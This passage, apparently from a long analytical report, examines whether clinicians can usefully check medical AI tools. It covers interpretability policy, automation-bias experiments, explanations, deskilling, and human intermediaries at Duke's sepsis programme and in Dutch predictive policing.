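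Interpretable models may be nearly as accurate as opaque ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues discuss, calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for structured data whose entries have a natural meaning. Such data are common in medicine. She would allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions only if no interpretable model could match them. She and Joanna Radin also point to image-reading models that became more interpretable without losing much accuracy. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, London replies that interpretable models often take far longer to train.

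A well-known example of a fault that opacity can hide comes from a model for pneumonia. A neural network predicted patients' risk of death more accurately than simpler models did, but it ranked people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a simpler model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and change it. However, the network's ranking could be correct for patients who received the usual care. Using it to decide who needed intensive care would be dangerous, but a clear label could warn doctors against that use without making the model interpretable.

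At their annual meeting in June 2025, AMA delegates adopted a policy on explainable AI tools, described in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025). Under the policy, explainable tools with safety and efficacy data should be the norm in clinical care. Exceptions should be rare and justified, and should still require those data. A qualified person must be able to interpret the explanation and act on it, and an independent body, such as a regulator or specialty society, must decide whether a tool counts as explainable. Developers' concerns about intellectual property should not outweigh the need for explanations. The AMA also says that explainability is no substitute for clinical trials, so its policy adds to London's demand for proof.

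The council's report explains the reasoning behind the policy with the example of a doctor considering antibiotics. If a tool's only output is "do not treat", she may feel pressed to comply and will struggle to tell the patient why. The council imagines a fuller output that compares the patient with 5,000 similar people and gives an 80% chance of a mild viral infection and a 5% chance of a severe bacterial one. The doctor could then notice what the comparison leaves out, such as a culture or the infections going round locally. This output would certainly be more useful, but it would show little about how the software calculated the result. A steward could provide much the same information about an opaque tool.

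The AMA's definition also seems to allow opaque models with an explanation added afterwards, which Hatherley and colleagues consider a poor substitute for interpretable ones. One method the council describes, occlusion sensitivity, removes a small part of an image, reruns the software and records how far the score falls. Hundreds of repetitions can produce a heat map of the areas that affected the score most. Another method, LIME, makes small changes to the input and fits a simple equation to the resulting changes in output.

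Such explanations can mislead because they only approximate what the model does. The AMA council warns that LIME may become less reliable the more a patient differs from those in the training data, which is when a clinician most needs help. It also quotes January 2025 draft guidance in which the FDA says that poorly designed explanations could "significantly mislead users" and asks developers to test them. Even an accurate explanation of why a model gave a result does not show that the result is right.

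The AMA's policy may not remove the need for interpreters either. A heat map on a CT scan is of little use to a family doctor, so the "qualified human" who interprets the explanation might be a radiologist or an interpreting specialist. The council also doubts that AI will ever be truly explainable. At its next annual meeting, the AMA asked for enough information to support sound clinical decisions (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). Depending on the tool, that could include its data sources and a grading of the medical evidence, which a doctor can check without following the model's calculations.

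Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) propose a different redesign of the tools in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*. They object that most tools give doctors a finished conclusion that competes with their own judgement. They would prefer tools that help doctors reason well, for instance by countering the tendency to stick to a first impression despite later evidence.

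### Removing the human check

If a tool is more accurate than the clinicians who check it, their checking may do harm. The doctor who overrode the tool in 50 patients and was right about only 20 of them reduced the number of correct decisions from 900 to 890. An interpreting specialist would be worth hiring only if she improved decisions about when to override the tool by enough to justify her salary, and a hospital could avoid that expense by accepting the tool's results. The 2025 review of 52 studies, in which physicians using AI did no better than the AI alone, gives this argument some support.

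Dropping the check could also let a clinic with no specialist offer a test that it could not otherwise provide. Researchers have already tested an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease in primary care offices. A check by someone who cannot recognise the tool's errors may also reassure patients without protecting them.

However, a tool that outperforms an unaided doctor may still do worse than a doctor using the tool. In the example, the tool was right for 900 patients and the doctor alone for 800, but a doctor who chose well when to override the tool was right for 920, so removing her would make care worse. A hospital therefore has to compare the tool alone with clinicians using the tool, on the same kinds of patient.

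Opponents of removal also point to information that the tool lacks. Sokol and colleagues describe two patients whose measurements match at one moment, although one is recovering and nearly ready to go home while the other is declining and will soon need critical care. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both, but a doctor who saw them the day before can tell them apart. A developer could add earlier measurements to the model, but would have to anticipate which parts of a patient's history matter. Sokol and colleagues accept that wider context matters little for some self-contained image-reading tasks. The case for removing the check is therefore stronger for reading retinal photographs than for detecting sepsis.

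Rare diseases are a further difficulty, because missing them barely lowers a tool's overall accuracy. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual tumour that hardly appears in the training data. A tool that misses every such tumour loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, so it could still outperform doctors on average. Doctors miss rare diseases too, but a doctor who finds a case puzzling can order another test or ask a colleague.

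Patients may also want a say in whether a machine decides alone. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which people were less likely to prioritize explanations over accuracy in health care than in other fields. The AMA's council cites studies in which patients' trust fell when AI was opaque or displaced their physician's experience. These findings are compatible, because someone can accept an unexplained test result and still want to discuss it with a doctor. Consent to an autonomous test would require at least telling patients that no clinician will check the result and offering an alternative to those who object.

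A supporter of removal could meet many of these objections by using the tool only for straightforward patients and sending the rest to a doctor. Someone would still have to sort the patients, so clinical judgement would come before the result instead of after it. That comes close to AMA policy, under which physicians should apply their judgement earlier in a patient's care as the potential for harm increases. According to Henry, AMA delegates went further in 2026, calling for laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work at the treating physician's direction, and for a study of whether and how to license such tools. The AMA represents physicians, who have an interest in keeping this role, but that does not refute the arguments about context and rare diseases.

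### What each position says is missing

If a radiologist overrode an AI tool's flag on a nodule that turned out to be cancer, the four positions would lead to different changes in the hospital.

| What is missing | What the hospital would need | What somebody would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Guidance on when she can override a flag and whom she must consult | Find out whether a patient fits the rule |
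| Proof | Trials of how patients fare when radiologists use the software | Check that the results hold locally |
| A better tool | A model whose steps she can follow | Judge whether the model left out something important |
| Less human involvement | A system in which a flag leads straight to the next test | Decide which patients the software should assess |

Some of these changes are compatible. A regulator could demand trials and also write rules for overrides, as Smith and colleagues would like. The changes conflict most over overrides, which guidance would regulate, interpretable models are meant to improve, and removing the human check would eliminate. The best approach depends on how often clinicians are right when they reject a tool's result. If they are usually wrong, better guidance would mostly be instructions not to override.

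## Evidence on whether clinicians can tell when a tool is wrong

Checking an AI tool's results is better than accepting them all only if the clinician corrects more errors than she introduces. Researchers have measured both in experiments, often by giving clinicians cases with known diagnoses and making some of the AI's answers wrong on purpose.

### When checking beats accepting every result

Take a tool that answers a yes-or-no question. Let a be its accuracy, d the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrides. After her check:

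final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

The first term counts the right answers she leaves alone, and the second counts the errors she fixes. The total is higher than a, the accuracy of the tool by itself, only if:

d ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a)

To improve on the accuracy of a tool that is right 90% of the time, a clinician must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. For a tool that is right 99% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely. If she catches half of the errors, she must override fewer than about one in 18 right answers with the first tool, and fewer than about one in 200 with the second. The same clinician could therefore improve on the less accurate tool but do worse than the more accurate one.

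The doctor in the earlier example overrode a tool with 90% accuracy in 50 of 1,000 patients. Her ratio was 21 if 35 of those overrides were correct, but only 6 if 20 were correct.

This formula counts all errors equally, but missing a cancer is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose it is 20 times as bad. Dismissing flags then helps overall only if the clinician removes more than 20 false alarms for every cancer she dismisses, while searching unflagged scans for cancers becomes much easier to justify. In the referral clinic, the nodule software leaves 10 cancers unflagged among 820 scans. A radiologist who found five of them could raise almost 100 new false alarms and still do more good than harm, compared with only four if all errors counted equally.

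### How often clinicians catch errors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced some of the most worrying figures. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, assuming that 30% of suggestions are wrong.

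| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | d ÷ f | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 2.6 | 71% |

A reader who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Readers needed a ratio above 2.3 to beat that, and only the very experienced group achieved it. However, the AI product was fictitious, and radiologists might soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong so often. The experiment shows how radiologists respond to bad advice from a source they have reason to believe, which is a harder test than they face on most working days.

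Readers may also be worse at catching cancers the AI misses than at rejecting its false alarms, which is a problem for patients if a missed cancer is the more serious error. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The radiologists looked at these cases less often and for less time. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that they handled false alarms much better and kept good specificity. These results suggest that a hospital should worry about the clinic's 820 unflagged scans at least as much as its 180 flagged ones.

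Clinicians also reject good advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model. When their first answer was wrong and the model was right, they switched to the right answer only 64.3% of the time. When their first answer was right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer only 64.6% of the time. Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

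*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice. Training that makes clinicians suspicious of every result will lead them to reject a larger share of wrong results, but also a larger share of correct ones. With an accurate tool, a small rise in the share of correct results rejected can outweigh a large rise in the share of wrong results rejected.

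Other experiments found similar but smaller effects. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases before and after seeing AI advice. Right advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 7, so such advice would improve their overall accuracy only if it were right more than 70% of the time. In a small experiment on autism diagnosis, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants were right in 62.5% of cases when the tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. At those rates, participants would be right more often if they always accepted the tool's result, as long as the tool's accuracy was above about 52%.

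All these counts depend on knowing the right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants labelled medical images with AI help. Judged by the original labels, their checking lowered accuracy from about 70% of trials for the AI alone to about 65%. On 27 of the images, judged against an independent radiologist's standard, it raised accuracy from about 78% to about 81%. Most of that reversal comes from restricting the analysis to those images. But faulty labels will still lead researchers to count some sensible decisions as automation bias, and correcting the labels of just five images cut the measured rate of following wrong advice from 11.4% to 7.8%.

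### Explanations

An explanation should help clinicians reject an AI tool's wrong results without making them reject more of the right ones. Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test of this idea in JAMA in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that they randomly assigned hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with explanations (226 clinicians) or predictions alone (231). Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

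Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that ordinary predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. In the same study, predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* puts accuracy with the biased model at 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that chance could explain. An accompanying editorial warned that time pressure in ordinary practice would probably make such errors worse.

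Heat maps have not done much better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map, but the second gain was not significant. The heat map may still have a small benefit, but the surgeons were seeing the same scans for the third time, which might also have improved their accuracy.

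Explanations can also lead physicians to accept a wrong answer faster. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) described an experiment in which physicians tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was right, when they saw a local explanation, which concerns the particular result. When the diagnosis was wrong, they reached the right answer only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones, which concern how the tool works more generally.

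Beginners may be especially vulnerable. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over no explanation. Students who saw misleading explanations could not tell from their confidence which answers were right, so asking them to seek help only when unsure would not have worked.

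The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, while the other formats did not significantly improve scores.

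Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their data on how often radiologists adopted the model's diagnosis only partly support this conclusion.

| Format | Adopted a right diagnosis | Adopted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
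| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was also right. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw five possibilities, but no more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. Their advantage over the diagnosis-only group came from accepting more right diagnoses. The model was also right slightly more often when it produced step-by-step reasoning (80% of cases against 75%), but the radiologists' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness. The radiologists did not seem to depend much on the quality of the reasoning, since they adopted 94% of right diagnoses that came with a faulty explanation and 91% of those with a sound one.

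When there are more than two possible answers, clinicians who reject a wrong diagnosis must also find the right one. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but to finish below its 80% accuracy, they must have found the right diagnosis in fewer than four in ten of those cases. The yes-or-no formula therefore overstates how well checkers do if d counts every wrong answer they reject, so d should count only those they replace with the right answer.

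Some researchers hope that clinicians will do better if they can explore the data behind a result. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a tool called AICare with 16 clinicians and students in kidney medicine and obstetrics in China. The tool shows a patient's estimated risk as a curve over time, ranks the factors behind that estimate and lets the user inspect each factor's trend. A language model adds a written summary. Each participant judged five cases with the tool and five without it.

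The clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence with AICare. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy only for the eight clinicians at one kidney unit, who were right in 29 of 40 judgements (72.5%) with the tool and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (p = 0.619). The model alone was right in 80% of the test cases. Accuracy seemed to rise among the five senior clinicians and fall among the three junior ones, but those groups are too small to support any conclusion. The rise in confidence is better established than any rise in accuracy, which is concerning.

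### Training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors would be subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

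Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The scores are averages over all six cases, so if the errors didn't lower scores in the three unaltered cases, the gap in the altered ones was about 28 points.

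This trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training does not make physicians immune to bad advice. However, it doesn't cleanly measure automation bias, because the comparison group received more good advice, and sensibly using that advice would have raised their scores. The trial would have needed a third group without AI to separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of useful help.

The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. Untrained physicians might have done much worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 licensed physicians, has the same limitation. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign only some clinicians to a course, then show both groups the same mix of right and wrong results.

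A prompt at the moment of decision may help even physicians trained in AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 such physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT 5.1, but three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

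The benchmark figure was the same in every case, so it could not have helped the physicians identify which recommendations to doubt. The traffic light could, but the trial tested both signals together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The method may also work less well outside the experiment. The researchers had inserted the errors, so three other models had a good chance of spotting them. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so all three could give a wrong diagnosis a green light.

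Medical training may protect clinicians against wrong AI suggestions more than training in AI does, especially when they can examine the evidence directly. The very experienced mammogram readers caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, also found much less automation bias among those with more training. It included only about 20 residents, who read written descriptions instead of images, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The dermatology experiment found no significant difference between early-career and established doctors in how much they gained from AI.

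### Doctors and AI as a team

A doctor working with an AI can outperform a doctor working alone and still do worse than the AI alone. For example, the 46 physicians who improved with a language model might have scored even higher by copying all its answers.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), fifty physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Half had a language model as well as the usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which did not differ significantly. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access to the model evidently did not benefit from most of this advantage.

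Two reviews suggest that this is common. In the 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. Medical Economics cites an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that combining people with AI improved results where the people performed better than the AI, but worsened them where the AI performed better. The formula predicts something similar, because a more accurate tool leaves its checker fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to wrongly overrule.

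These averages do not show that every check is harmful. They combine different tasks, tools and kinds of clinician, some of whom may have had a high enough ratio to help. Many of the studies also used written cases, in which someone has already gathered and selected the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based assistant that suggested diagnoses while physicians were still gathering information. It argues that the benefit may also depend on how the AI's output fits into a physician's developing reasoning. Medical Economics takes both reviews from a JAMA essay arguing that autonomous AI may outperform supervised AI. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. Two of its authors also have financial interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs a health AI company, and Vinod Khosla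 has investments in that company and in OpenAI.

### Loss of skill

Checking could also become less effective if clinicians lose the skill it requires. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after.

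A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study does not prove that AI caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the difference. The centres also still performed some colonoscopies without AI after introducing it, and may have chosen different patients for those. A stronger test would randomly assign some endoscopists to regular sessions without AI and compare their unaided detection rates with those of colleagues who always used it.

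Clinicians can also learn from an AI tool. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a tool called AI Consult reviewed clinicians' work during patient visits and gave a red alert for serious problems. Over time, clinicians who received the alerts made fewer common mistakes even before the tool responded. However, the least responsive clinicians did not improve steadily and may have stopped paying attention to the tool.

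This evidence also has a weakness, because the tool's own ratings determined which visits counted as beginning with a serious mistake. The clinicians may have become better doctors, or they may partly have learned what to write to avoid a red alert. Human ratings could not easily settle this, because two raters agreed only weakly about which visits contained errors. The two studies also concern different kinds of skill. A colonoscopy tool does some of the endoscopist's looking, while AI Consult commented on work the clinician had already done. A hospital that wants radiologists to remain able to catch the nodule software's errors might therefore have them read each scan before they see the flag.

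### What it took to question a tool

Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed radiologists using AI at work in a large US hospital, whereas experiments ask clinicians to respond to a result within minutes. The tools assessed breast cancer, lung cancer and the age of children's bones. The researchers' article, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), reports that the tools often left radiologists less certain, because the results differed from their first opinion and came without reasons.

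Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer regularly took the AI's results into account in their final judgements. They worked out how the tool's results related to their own conclusions, a habit the researchers call AI interrogation. The radiologists in the other two settings did not do this, and the tools contributed little to their decisions, even though the hospital could truthfully say that a person was reviewing the results.

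Questioning an AI tool's output takes time. In the AICare study, which recorded the screens of nine senior and three junior clinicians, the seniors inspected individual points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the juniors. The seniors took 132 seconds per case with the tool and 114 without it, although this difference was not statistically significant. A radiologist with a long queue may not be able to spare extra time for every result. Fieldwork like Lebovitz's cannot establish whether questioning the tool made diagnoses more accurate, and lung nodules may simply be easier to re-examine than the features the other tools assessed.

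### Which findings apply to specialists

Most of these experiments tested the people who would ask an interpreting specialist for help, so they show the need for help more clearly than they show who could provide it. Some findings suggest that a specialist would make mistakes too. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists relied too heavily on AI systems that gave explanations. Technical knowledge evidently does not stop people from being tempted to accept a plausible explanation. A specialist who read heat maps for colleagues might make the same mistakes as they do, and her mistakes would carry more authority.

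The results on AI training apply only loosely to an interpreting specialist. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course, which is closer to what reformers want for every clinician than to a two-year fellowship. They also had to judge each recommendation from the case and ordinary reference sources, while a specialist would also have the tool's local track record.

The traffic-light trial comes closest to testing what a specialist would add, because it gave physicians a reason to trust some recommendations more than others. Its result supports giving physicians this kind of information, but in the trial software provided it, and a steward could set up a similar display.

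None of these experiments gave clinicians advice from an interpreting specialist. A trial that did would need at least three groups working on the same cases: one with the tool alone, one with the tool and a printed summary of its local performance, and one with the tool, the summary and a specialist they could call. Without the second group, researchers could not tell whether the specialist's judgement had helped or only the performance figures the specialist supplied. They would also need to count the errors each group corrected and the right answers it changed to wrong ones.

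Such a trial would have to be large if it relied on the tool's natural errors. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, 1,000 decisions in each group would include only about 100 errors. If one group corrected half of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 60%, too wide to detect a modest benefit from the specialist. Researchers can plant extra errors to save time, as trials in this field often do, but clinicians who see frequent mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

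## What happened when people were placed between an algorithm and its users

Outside experiments, some organisations have put people between an algorithm and its users. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina asked nurses to take a sepsis tool's alerts to emergency doctors. The Dutch police asked office staff to interpret crime predictions for station managers. Neither group had the training that supporters of a new specialist role want, so these cases show more about how the position affects the people in it than about what a trained specialist could achieve.

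### A phone call instead of a pop-up

Duke had already tried alerting doctors directly. An earlier system showed pop-ups more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019, *The Human Body is a Black Box*). For its next attempt, Sepsis Watch, the hospital had a nurse from the rapid response team screen the alerts and phone the doctor. This team goes to patients anywhere in the hospital who suddenly get worse.

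Duke therefore introduced an intermediary to spare doctors from alarms, and not to explain the model. The model is opaque, and its developers made no deliberate effort to explain its output. This is how the system worked when it went live in November 2018:

1. Every hour, the model uses each emergency patient's vital signs, test results, drugs and medical history to estimate the risk of sepsis within four hours. Every five minutes, a separate set of rules checks whether the patient already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis.
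2. A tablet shows each patient as a coloured card. Black means that the patient meets the criteria, and red means high risk.
3. The nurse phones the senior emergency doctor about every black or red card.
4. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. The nurse may not diagnose or treat.
5. If the doctor decides to treat, the nurse tracks the tests and drugs due over the next six hours and chases any that are missing.

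*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a department with around 200 visits a day, about 14 patients met the criteria and about seven were at high risk on an average day. One nurse at a time carried the tablet while keeping her other duties around the hospital. The team chose the threshold partly to protect her time, and considered four high-risk alerts an hour the most one nurse should handle.

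A card turned red when the score passed 60%, but the positive predictive value at that threshold was only 20%. A nurse who told a doctor that a patient had a 60% chance of sepsis would have badly overstated the risk. At that rate, only one or two of the day's seven red cards would be for patients who were developing sepsis, so most calls about red cards would be false alarms.

### What the nurses added

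The designers expected the nurses to pass on the risk category, but the nurses also began, without being asked, to read the patient's record before they called. They read why the patient had come in, the medical history, the test results and the notes that emergency staff were writing. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) quotes one nurse's usual opening, in which she mentions something from the chart, such as antibiotics the doctor has already ordered, to show that she has looked at the case.

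In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this effort repair work, meaning the work of mending how people work together after new software disrupts it. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, which included working around differences of rank and choosing how to tell a doctor about a risk score. Elish and Watkins argue that organisations often overlook and undervalue it. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk with Duke nurse practitioner Dina Sarro and a manager on the project, adds that the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules.

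Some doctors asked why the software had picked out a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. But a nurse who had read the chart could offer reasons to suspect sepsis, which gave the doctor something to act on even though they did not explain the score. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs a justification even if the model's output can't be explained, and that getting from the output to a justified decision takes a lot of work. This is the best evidence from Duke in favour of intermediaries, because it shows that someone can help a doctor without knowing how the model reached its score.

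The nurse's reasons overlapped with the score, however, because the model had already used the test results and vital signs she was reading. If she told a doctor that the patient had a red card and also a high lactate, a blood result that can indicate sepsis, the doctor could easily count the lactate twice.

One emergency doctor noticed a related problem. A call from Sepsis Watch reliably came about an hour after the doctor ordered blood cultures, and the doctor suspected that the model gave the cultures too much weight. This is plausible, since the model's inputs included tests and drugs that staff order when they already suspect an infection. If so, the doctor's own suspicion sometimes triggered the nurse's call. Neither of them could have confirmed this, because nurses and doctors both told Sandhu and colleagues that they lacked the knowledge to judge whether the model was valid.

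### Rank, interruptions and delay

Before Sepsis Watch, the rapid response nurses had little to do with emergency doctors. After it was introduced, they were phoning senior people who often did not know them. One nurse said it would be hard to press a doctor to start antibiotics, but that it might be different if the nurses worked in the emergency department. In the early weeks, some doctors asked whether the calls were related to lawsuits.

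The ban on diagnosis protected the doctors' authority, but a nurse who thought a doctor was wrong could neither overrule the doctor nor explain the score, so she could only try to persuade. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that doctors tended not to treat patients whose vital signs were stable, although the tool was meant to catch patients before they became unstable. The project team may have made persuasion harder. To avoid seeming to challenge doctors, it described Sepsis Watch as a tool and never used the term "artificial intelligence", and some doctors did not understand that the model was making a prediction.

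Doctors had their own complaints. One described every call as an interruption, which was worse when it contained no new information. Another knew of at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call. Several wanted to hear about cases the software had caught and they had missed, which would have helped them decide how much to trust the software.

The calls also took time to get through. If the doctor was resuscitating someone, the nurse might wait an hour or two. Nurses sometimes delayed calling because they were uncomfortable assessing a patient from a nearly empty record and wanted to wait for more results. The model predicted only four hours ahead, so these delays could use up much of the warning time.

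Relaying messages through an extra person made things worse. At first, when a patient's treatment was incomplete, the rapid response nurse called the charge nurse who managed new arrivals, and the charge nurse was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The team soon had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. A hospital that adds a specialist to interpret AI results should likewise ask whether the specialist will speak to the person treating the patient directly or through someone else.

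In the interviews, nurses also thought the tool was accurate and improved care, and doctors said it had made the department more alert to sepsis. But Sandhu and colleagues interviewed only eight nurses and seven doctors, four of whom had helped develop the system. The project team had also given the nurses figures on the tool's success, so their good opinion did not come entirely from experience.

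### Whether patients did better

Between March and August 2018, before Sepsis Watch went live, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. In their 2020 article, Sendak and colleagues give these figures as a baseline for a planned before-and-after comparison but do not report its results.

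Even a large improvement would not show that the nurses' interpretation had helped. Duke's clinicians believed that most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up, not missed detection. A nurse who follows up on a missing dose of antibiotics could therefore save lives even if the score that prompted her call was uninformative.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that after another sepsis model was introduced in two emergency departments, deaths in hospital from sepsis were 1.9 percentage points lower and compliance with the recommended treatment was 5.0 points higher. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses reported telling the doctor of their concern, which they did in about 55% of cases. This fits the idea that a message from a person makes a difference. But nurses may have been more likely to speak up about the clearest cases,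 which doctors would have treated quickly anyway. Other changes in the departments could also explain part of the improvement. A hospital could test the intermediary's effect separately by sending a random half of the alerts straight to the doctor and the other half through a nurse.

Duke estimated that building and introducing the software took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. That is more than four years of full-time work for one person. The hospital also created a full-time post for someone to work with front-line staff and the departments involved. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the doctors.

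### How police staff came to replace the predictions

The Dutch police gave their intermediaries more freedom than Duke gave its nurses, who had to report every high-risk patient. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes what happened over 31 months of fieldwork, mostly at one station in a large city. The police software, the Crime Anticipation System, divided the country into small squares and predicted where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes would occur. It displayed the results as coloured squares on a map.

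Police managers never really looked at the system's map. Intelligence officers, who had previously worked in the back office searching databases for their colleagues, became responsible for turning it into advice. The data scientists who built the system assumed that the officers could explain its predictions without knowing how it produced them.

At first, the officers copied out everything. An officer had to select a time slot from a menu 168 times to make one weekly overview. The managers found the lists too long and vague, and tended to ignore them.

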